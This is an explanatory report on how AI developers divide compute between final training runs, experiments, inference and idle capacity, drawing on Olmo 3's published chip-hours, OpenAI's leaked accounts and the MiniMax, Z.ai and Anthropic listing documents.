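# Disclosing how AI developers split their compute between training, inference and research

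## What AI developers use compute for and how a split is measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on compute, the industry's term for computing capacity. It comes from specialised data-centre chips that do the arithmetic behind AI models. A developer can use the same chip to train a new model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. A developer's compute split is the share of its compute that goes to each use over a stated period, such as a quarter or a year.

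Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's data note for the research group Epoch AI. Few developers publish how they split such spending between uses. Outsiders estimate the split instead, and their results depend heavily on how they define each use and which unit they count in.

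### From first experiment to customer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. Many accounts of AI spending use only these two categories. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that the training category includes much more than the final training run, which produces the released model and includes its later fine-tuning stages. Before that run, developers use compute for experiments, including trial runs at various sizes, failed runs, ablations (runs that leave out one ingredient to see what it contributed) and models that are never released. They also generate synthetic data, which is training material that other models write. Research and development compute is the total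 of all this, including the final training run.

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published nearly all of its compute use. It is a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip-hours. The final run began with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, using about 6 trillion tokens (word fragments). This stage took about 1.05 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model. Shorter stages on curated data and long documents followed. Post-training then used worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. Near the end, the pipeline split to produce an "Instruct" version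 that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons at length first.

The final runs for Olmo 3 used 1.49 million H100-hours in total. Development used 6.85 million, or 82.2% of all hours, excluding synthetic data, which the team generated on different chips. Experiments took up 68.5% of the pretraining hours and more than 91% of the hours at every later stage. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says that the post-training figures are high because theory offers little guidance there, especially for reinforcement learning, so the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The 82.2% is based on measured hours, which makes it more reliable than most figures in this field, but it describes one research institute with fairly small models. Denain and Wu estimate a similar balance at OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

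Whether compute counts as part of the final run or as an experiment depends partly on how the run turns out. After releasing Olmo 3, the team let its best reinforcement learning run continue for another 21 days on 224 chips, then released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. If the result had been disappointing, those three weeks would have counted as an experiment.

Once a company releases a model, it needs compute for external deployment, which is inference that serves customers and the public for as long as the model is available. Developers also run internal inference for their own work. Staff use models to write code and analyse results, and increasingly hand whole pieces of research to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for regular disclosures, has a separate category for idle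 compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service. A split that leaves out idle chips will overstate every other use's share of the fleet.

### Where training and inference overlap

Reinforcement learning does the most to blur the line between training and inference. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the training loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The developer takes a batch of tasks, and the current model writes several attempts at each, which engineers call rollouts. A checker scores the attempts, the scores determine how the parameters change, and the updated model attempts the next batch. Because each update changes the model, it must keep generating new attempts.

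Writing those attempts is inference, and it takes most of the time. The survey cites earlier measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step; its own tests, on shorter outputs, gave 49% and 58%. In these setups the update waits for the attempts to finish, so the figures are shares of elapsed time and do not translate directly into shares of chips. Olmo 3 reports that in the final reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the chips that generated attempts used 68,500 chip-hours and the chips that updated the model used 27,400. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

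Morrison and colleagues call this generation work functionally identical to large-scale deployment. Gholipour and colleagues would qualify this, because although the software is the same, in training the slowest attempt can delay the rest, and the probabilities that the generating chips compute have to match those on the training side. Either way, the work is hard to classify in a compute split. Across the whole Olmo 3 project, experiments included, generating attempts took about 910,000 of 8.34 million H100-hours, or 11%. Sorting chips by what they are doing puts that share under inference, while sorting by purpose puts it under research and development, since no customer saw the output.

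*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), separates inference at deployment from inference during training for this reason, and links each to different policy consequences. A company that reports a rising share of "inference" could be gaining customers or using more inference to train its next model.

Research agents also make training and inference harder to separate. An agent uses inference to design an experiment, and the experiment it launches may be a training run. Dean and Larsen count coding agents, evaluations and reinforcement learning attempts as internal inference. This is workable, but it combines agent use, which is a sign of automated research, with reinforcement learning attempts, which are an ordinary part of training. Counting the attempts toward the training run they feed, and keeping "internal inference"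 for agents and other in-house use, separates the two. Two developers who follow different conventions could publish very different splits for identical uses of compute.

### Chip-hours, operations, power and dollars

A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does. Since chips differ, analysts often convert chip-hours to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by comparing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Unconverted chip-hours can be misleading. The Olmo team used 4.87 million hours on AMD processors to produce synthetic data, and these processors drew about a third of an H100's power. Morrison and colleagues warn that these hours are not directly comparable with H100-hours, though their overall total of about 13.2 million hours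 includes both. Synthetic data accounts for 37% of that total but only about 17% of the project's energy use, by their estimates.

The alternative is to count arithmetic operations in FLOP, the unit used in legal thresholds for training runs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximation that running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4N more. Training on a token therefore takes about 6N operations in total, three times as many as running the model on it.

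Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice, and it is always below 100%. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses 40%, a typical assumption for large training runs, to estimate their cost. Utilisation is lower in text generation because the model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters and stored context from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory speed therefore limits the speed of generation while the arithmetic units sit idle. Experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

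Denain and Wu link the units with a formula:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Multiplying chip-hours by the hourly price of a chip gives the cost in dollars. On chips with an assumed rating of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 8 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation and nearly 19 million at 15%. At $2 an hour, the run costs $16 million in the first case and $37 million in the second. Both utilisation figures lie within the paper's range for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, the paper's main text assumes 5% to 20% and its appendix 1% to 10%, which shows how roughly anyone outside a developer can estimate utilisation.

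To illustrate the effect on a split, suppose half of a fleet's chip-hours go to inference, 40% to experiments and 10% to a final training run, with the utilisation shown here.

| Use | Share of chip-hours | Utilisation | Share × utilisation | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Experiments | 40% | 20% | 8.0% | 41% |
| Final training run | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 21% |
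| Whole fleet | 100% | | 19.5% | 100% |

Each share of operations is the product in the fourth column divided by that column's total, 19.5%. When the unit changes from chip-hours to operations, the final training run's share doubles and inference drops from first place to second. Both splits are correct, but an outsider who has only the chip-hours needs each job's utilisation to calculate the operations. The result is sensitive to those utilisation figures. If inference ran at 25% utilisation instead of 15%, it would perform 51% of the operations.

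Real projects show the same effect. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller open model, reports about 4,000 chip-hours of post-training out of roughly 250,000, or 1.6%. Measured in operations, post-training comes to about 0.6% of the total, because utilisation during post-training stayed well below 10%.

A split measured in energy can differ from one measured in chip time or operations. In the final reinforcement learning of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, generation and updating each occupied chips for 2,853 hours. Generation used 4.7 times as much energy, because the updating chips spent much of their time waiting for attempts. But by the 2N and 6N rule, updating the model on an attempt takes about three times as many operations as generating it.

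Dollar figures also depend on prices and contracts. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips, growth late in the year, differences in energy efficiency and some mismatch in accounting, but does not settle on one. The two measures agree better for OpenAI alone. Its 1.9 gigawatts convert to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and its reported spending converts to 1.64 million. This is decent evidence for the size of OpenAI's fleet, but it does not show what the fleet was used for.

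### Owning, renting and using chips

The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how much compute its AI researchers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but use many of them for other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see, and Google also rents out capacity. Google's finance chief put the cloud division's share of the company's machine learning compute at around half in 2025, and some of that half runs Google DeepMind's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work took between a third and two-thirds of Google's total, but says this involves a good deal of guesswork. Developers can also rent compute from rivals, as when Elon Musk's xAI agreed in 2026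 to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

Cloud companies also sell access to developers' models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute used in these sales of Claude and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this capacity may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. All of it is inference for customers, so counting it also changes the split. If a developer uses half of its own fleet for inference, adding partner capacity equal to a quarter of that fleet raises the inference share from 50% to 60%. The developer could not necessarily use those extra chips for research, which is a fair reason to list them separately.

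### Who wants the split

Regulators want to use the compute split to gauge how fast AI is developing and how much of that work AI now does itself. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect automated research to shift compute towards internal inference, and they include the distribution of compute among the figures that governments could collect in confidence. Policymakers could use such data to decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests two more detailed comparisons, one between the compute used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, and the other between spending on inference for research and spending on researchers' salaries.

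Investors care about how compute is split because it helps them interpret a company's margins. Compute that serves customers is a cost of current sales, while research compute is spent in the hope of later sales and can be cut without turning customers away. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs reached 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That percentage alone does not show whether the product barely covers its costs or is profitable while the company spends heavily on research. This is why there is interest in the company's share-listing filing, which attributes less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of the year to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

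The public has a stake in the safety research share, the part of research and development compute that goes to studying or reducing risks from AI systems. People disagree about what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, meant to help outsiders follow the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the safety figure, which is the company's own estimate for a single week. Because the 6% is a share of research and development compute, safety's share of Anthropic's total compute would be smaller.

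## OpenAI's split, estimated from press reports and leaked accounts

OpenAI does not publish its compute split, but journalists have obtained enough of its financial documents for outsiders to attempt an estimate. The documents include figures prepared for investors, audited accounts, and records of what OpenAI owed Microsoft, a major shareholder and its largest cloud supplier. These sources all put research and development at more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024. For 2025, the share could be anywhere from half to three-quarters, depending on what the payments to Microsoft were for.

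### The estimate for 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that the $1 billion was only the part of the cost charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

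The doubling is a guess, but the result does not depend on it much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions a four-year schedule as an alternative, which would raise research and development to $7 billion. But the 2024 charge could include some spending from earlier years, which would make $5 billion too high. Research and development's share of compute is 74% on the two-year assumption, 80% on the four-year one, and 69% if the $1 billion is not doubled.

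The inference figure is less certain. The documents date from September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI found $1.8 billion plausible because it implied a margin of about 50% on OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, published by the independent journalist Ed Zitron in November 2025, cites documents that put inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud at $3.77 billion for 2024, about twice as much. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment to the Financial Times. If the higher figure is right, research and development's share falls to 57%, or to 51% with the lowest of the research figures above. None of these figures include the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

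Epoch AI also estimated how much of the $5 billion went into final training runs. OpenAI does not report the cost of individual models, so Epoch AI listed the models that the company released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025 and estimated the cost of each run separately. This window runs a few months behind the calendar year because models come out some time after they are trained. GPT-4.5, the most expensive model on the list, was probably trained from May to September 2024 and came out in early 2025.

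For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations used in training. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, together with an outside estimate, suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days and cost $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million.

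For the other models, Epoch AI estimated compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars using standard assumptions about utilisation and price. It estimated GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or $16 million to $81 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. It assumed that the o-series, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length, needed an additional 1% to 30% of the compute already spent on the models they were built from.

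The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of research and development compute and 7% of the total. That they were a small share is more certain than the split between research and inference. Even with each of the GPT-4.5 ranges at its upper end, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion spent on research and development compute. The main weakness is that the method matches runs by release date, so if OpenAI finished a large run in 2024 and released the model after March 2025, or not at all, the run counts as an experiment. Epoch AI finds a similar proportion at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, if it excludes the company's video models.

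### The audited accounts for 2025

In June 2026, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times confirmed them with people familiar with the matter, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). OpenAI has not released the accounts, and in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (2026), Garfinkle reserved judgement on leaked numbers that a public filing might soon replace. Still, audited totals for a finished year are better evidence than the partly forecast figures behind the 2024 estimate.

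The accounts also break down what OpenAI paid Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* worked out Microsoft's share of each line.

| Expense in 2025 | Total, $ billion | Paid to Microsoft, $ billion | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |

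Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering what a company sells. TechSpot attributes the rise in cost of revenue mostly to inference, and research and development expense mostly to training and payments to infrastructure partners. On that reading, the split would be 72 to 28. But research and development expense also includes researchers' pay and company shares, as well as training data. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, put these and related office costs at about $6 billion for 2025.

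The payments to Microsoft are a better guide, since Microsoft mostly sells OpenAI computing rather than staff or data. If the $10.59 billion was all research compute and the $6.05 billion was all inference, the split was about 64% research and 36% inference. Adding the small marketing payment to inference, assuming it covered free users, makes the split 62% to 38%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a different split for OpenAI's compute in 2025, roughly even between inference and research and development (R&D). Sevilla and colleagues give the figures behind this split, which are $8.3 billion for R&D compute and, according to press reports, over $8 billion for inference. In September 2026, after the leak, Epoch AI still put R&D compute at about $8 billion, compared with $19 billion for all R&D in the leaked accounts. The $8 billion estimate is at least $2 billion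 less than OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft alone.

### Why the two figures for 2025 differ

One possible reason is that the payments to Microsoft were not all for compute, but excluding the rest would widen the disagreement. Under a reported agreement, Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would be $2.6 billion on 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. Accounting rules would normally place this share in cost of revenue, as Sevilla and colleagues note, and it is too large to fit in the $527 million of marketing payments. Removing it would leave only $3.4 billion of the cost-of-revenue payments for inference, and the split would become 76 to 24.

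The revenue share may have been smaller than this. Zitron's earlier documents show $866 million of these payments in the first nine months of 2025. That implies much less revenue than OpenAI reported, and Zitron could not explain the difference. If fourth-quarter payments matched the third quarter's, the total for the year would be about $1.3 billion and the split would be 69 to 31, even further from equal.

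Press reports put OpenAI's cloud compute spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion, which is less than the $17.2 billion it paid to Microsoft. Subtracting the $2.6 billion revenue share from the Microsoft payments leaves $14.6 billion for compute from Microsoft, and therefore $1.7 billion for compute from other providers.

On the reported figures, OpenAI's inference spending would fall short of its $10.59 billion of research payments even if those other suppliers did a disproportionate amount of inference. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company had depended on a single compute provider three years earlier and now used several. By 2026 its main suppliers also included Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. To match the research payments, OpenAI would have had to spend $4.5 billion on inference beyond what it paid Microsoft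 under cost of revenue. The reported total leaves only $1.7 billion, some of which may have gone to research.

If anything, the accounts leave room for more research compute. Subtracting the $6 billion that Sevilla and colleagues allow for pay, data and offices from the audited $19.18 billion leaves about $13 billion. Adding $8 billion of inference would exceed the $16.3 billion of cloud spending, so the $13 billion probably includes other things. Their estimate left out acquisitions, for example, and their figure for pay was rough.

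The cost of serving free users is a more promising explanation. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and only about 50 million subscribers, according to TechSpot. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. They infer that most of the remainder, around $4 billion, served free users, and suspect that OpenAI books this under sales and marketing because free access is its main form of advertising. Reported sales and marketing spending was $2 billion in the first half of 2025, while an earlier report put it at $300 million for all of 2024.

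Several other figures fit this account. The audited sales and marketing expense for 2024 was $1.11 billion, so the $300 million figure must have been incomplete. For 2025, subtracting a $2.6 billion revenue share from cost of revenue leaves $4.9 billion, close to the $4.5 billion for paying users. The Information also reports a "compute margin" of about 70% for October 2025, which counts only the cost of running models for paying users.

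OpenAI appears to use a broader measure as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives OpenAI's adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) as 33% for 2025. This implies about $8.8 billion of direct costs, which is large enough to include the cost of serving free users. The audited cost of revenue implies a margin of 43%. Estimates of inference costs based on a reported "margin" could therefore be very different, depending on which measure the reporter saw.

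Free users are unlikely to account for all of the $4 billion of inference, because Microsoft's part in sales and marketing is small. Even if all $527 million of it paid for free users, and OpenAI also used the entire $1.7 billion from other suppliers to serve them, sales and marketing would contain about $2.2 billion of inference, a little over half of the $4 billion. If the press figures are right, OpenAI must have booked the rest elsewhere, and research and development is the largest line left.

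The earlier leak also suggests that OpenAI booked some inference as research and development. Zitron's documents put Azure inference at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. But OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under cost of revenue and sales and marketing came to only $6.6 billion for the whole year, and part of that was probably revenue share. If both leaks are accurate, OpenAI booked at least $2.1 billion of inference this way. That is close to the $2.3 billion gap between its research payments to Microsoft and Epoch AI's figure for research compute, though the match may be partly luck, since the inference figure stops in September. Moving a sum of this size between categories is enough to turn a 64 to 36 split into a roughly even one.

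The table compares the main readings. Each row divides the compute it covers into research and development and inference, in billions of dollars.

| Reading of 2025 | Research and development | Inference | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to Microsoft at face value | 10.6 | 6.0 | 64% |
| The same, less a 20% revenue share | 10.6 | 3.4 | 76% |
| Reported cloud total, with all research payments to Microsoft counted as research compute | 10.6 | 5.7 | 65% |
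| Epoch AI's roughly even split | 8.3 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Payments to Microsoft, using Zitron's nine-month inference figure | at most 8.5 | at least 8.7 | at most 50% |

A 76% share for research and development is hard to accept, because the press reports of more than $8 billion of inference would have to be badly wrong. Whether the share is about 50% or 65% depends on how OpenAI used the inference that it seems to have booked as research. If the outputs went to free users, this was external deployment and Epoch AI's even split is about right. If it was internal inference, synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts, it belongs with research and development and the share is nearer 65%. The leaked figures do not separate these uses.

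### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has directly published only one measure of its compute, its total capacity. Friar puts this at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and converts them to H100-equivalents. The calculation for the end of 2025 is as follows.

1. Epoch AI starts with 1,900 megawatts and allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, and for some error in OpenAI's own figure.
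2. It decides what the power figure covers. It gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the power of the computing equipment alone. The other possibility is that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, in which case Epoch AI divides it by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The median after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts.
3. It estimates which chips used this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about one quarter for installation.
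4. It divides each chip type's power by the power needed per chip, including a share of the server and networking equipment, and converts the resulting number of chips to H100-equivalents by rated speed.

The third step matters because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. In this model, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents in a data centre with only H100s, and about 1,210 in one with only GB200s. The 1,300 megawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 would support 0.9 million H100-equivalents if they powered only H100s, and 1.6 million if they powered only GB200s.

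Epoch AI's median estimates, based on power capacity, put OpenAI's computing capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. By these estimates, computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, while power grew 9.5-fold. An estimate based on cloud spending agrees closely for 2025 but gives 506,000 for 2024, about a third higher. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method requires estimating the rate of spending at year-end from the whole year's bill.

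The conversion gives a total but no split, because a chip counts the same whether it is training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. Epoch AI says that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development in 2025, but it calculated this by applying the roughly even split in spending to the total from power. Any error in the spending split therefore carries over to the chip estimate.

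Dividing chips in proportion to dollars also assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute for each use. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. The difference in compute per dollar may be small for recent Nvidia chips. In an August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and a GB200 for $3.30, or about $1.30 per H100-equivalent. An H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory, cost $1.60 an hour.

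The power figure is also hard to compare with the accounts because it describes the end of December, while they cover a whole year in which OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled. A data centre that opened in the autumn could have changed the December split without much effect on the annual one. The disclosed power probably excludes the machines Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, and counting them would raise the inference share.

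### Accounts and plans for 2026

OpenAI filed a draft listing document confidentially with the US securities regulator in June 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has since put off any public listing until 2027, so full accounts may not be public until then. The most recent results, from unnamed sources, are that quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, while adjusted losses widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Revenue and losses do not show how OpenAI splits its compute, and neither the leaked 2025 figures nor the power disclosures separate out safety research, for which OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute in 2023.

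OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information's account of internal documents. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives projected inference costs of $14.1 billion, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. The total of about $46 billion is fairly close to the $50 billion of compute spending that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in testimony, as reported by Epoch AI. On these projections, research and development would take about 69% of compute, which is a clear increase if the 2025 split was even but a small one if the share was already 65%.

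Actual inference spending could easily be higher than planned. In 2025 OpenAI aimed for an adjusted gross margin of 46% but achieved 33%, after demand for ChatGPT and its other services exceeded expectations and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice.

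## Share-listing documents from MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic

A company that offers shares to the public has to publish its accounts and can face legal claims if they mislead investors. Three AI developers have published accounts that partly reveal how they split their compute. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic filed for a US listing in October 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai reported what they spent on research and development compute. Anthropic, which spends about a hundred times as much on compute as MiniMax, reported only a single figure for the whole company, but outsiders can use it to estimate roughly how much of the compute could have gone to paying customers.

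### The two Hong Kong prospectuses

Epoch AI took the following figures, in millions of dollars, from the two prospectuses. The last column is research and development's share of the two kinds of compute combined.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
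| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

Both companies spent far more on research compute than they earned, and 2.5 to 3 times as much on it as on staff.

Accountants can sort costs by function, such as research or serving customers, or by nature, such as computing or labour. The two prospectuses do both, listing computing for research separately from computing for customers. This makes them more useful for working out how compute is split than OpenAI's leaked accounts, in which the research line combines computing with pay and data.

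The Z.ai figure is incomplete because, as Denain and Wu point out, it covers only fees to outside computing suppliers. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus does not state how much of that equipment's cost was for research. MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud companies, so its figure should be complete.

Denain and Wu use slightly different figures because they needed a full year of spending. They give $141 million for MiniMax from October 2024 to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai from July 2024 to June 2025. These are hard to reconcile with the table. MiniMax cannot have spent $142 million in nine months and $141 million in the twelve months that include them. For Z.ai, the two figures imply that research compute rose from $33 million in one half-year to $183 million in the next. A mismatch in periods or definitions seems more likely than such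 a jump.

### From operations to dollars

Neither company reported how much of its research compute went into final training runs. But both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run and compared the total with the reported spending. As in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, they assumed a model comes out about a quarter after the company pays for its compute. They therefore compared MiniMax's spending with the estimated cost of the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's with that of the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

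For each model, they started with the number of operations used in training, mostly from Epoch AI's database. Where a company had published too little to calculate this, they used a range they thought was 90% likely to contain the true number. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

They then converted operations to chip-hours. They assumed that the companies trained on Nvidia's H800, which has the same rated speed as an H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips, so they used a lower utilisation than Epoch AI normally does, 15% to 35% for pretraining and for fine-tuning on worked examples. MiniMax trained MiniMax-M2 in 8-bit arithmetic, so for that model only, Denain and Wu assumed a rated speed about 50% higher, which cuts the estimated chip-hours by about a third.

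The last step was to multiply the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $16 million to $37 million at a fixed $2 an hour, and $12 million to $56 million across the full range of prices.

To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing a new utilisation and price each time, and looked at the spread of the results. Within each repetition they used the same utilisation and price for every model, because they reasoned that these mostly reflect market conditions. This makes the final range wider, because with separate draws for each model, a guess that was too high for one would often offset a guess that was too low for another.

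Reinforcement learning is a weak point in the method. If utilisation is in the appendix's lower range rather than the main text's, this stage would cost roughly three times as much. The effect on the totals depends on how much reinforcement learning the companies did.

### The share that went to final training runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax (about $32 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (about $27 million), compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024.

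These percentages are rough because the cost of the final runs is estimated from an assumed price and utilisation. Total spending comes from the companies' accounts, so errors in those assumptions don't affect it. Z.ai's share is about 6% if both assumptions are at the cheap end of their ranges and about 27% if both are at the expensive end.

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on the cost of training one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax published little about how it trained the model, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They defend the median because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the products that matter most to their sales. Revenue is a reasonable but loose guide to training cost. If the other models' cost stays at its median, varying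 Hailuo's cost across the estimated range moves MiniMax's final-run share from 16% to 48%.

Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu acknowledge that this figure is too low for the rest of the company, because they removed Hailuo's final run but left its experiments in the total. The prospectus does not disclose how much research compute went to video. If video's share of that compute matched its share of revenue, final runs took about 18% of the remainder.

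Final runs come out at less than half of the total in each of these cases, though only just at the top of the Hailuo range. The mismatched periods are unlikely to change that. If MiniMax's $142 million covers only nine months, the full-year total must be higher and the final runs' share smaller. If MiniMax spent at its average 2025 rate in the missing quarter, the year's total would be $189 million and the share would be 17%.

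The differences between the companies are much less certain. Denain and Wu asked whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from published work, rumours or the outputs of stronger models. If so, these companies should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Most of the gap between MiniMax's share and those of the other two also comes from a video model whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question, which seems right.

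### One compute figure for all of Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it added third-quarter results in an amended version a week later. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives the main compute figures from the amended version. "Compute and infrastructure" cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The third quarter accounted for $9.9 billion of the 2026 total.

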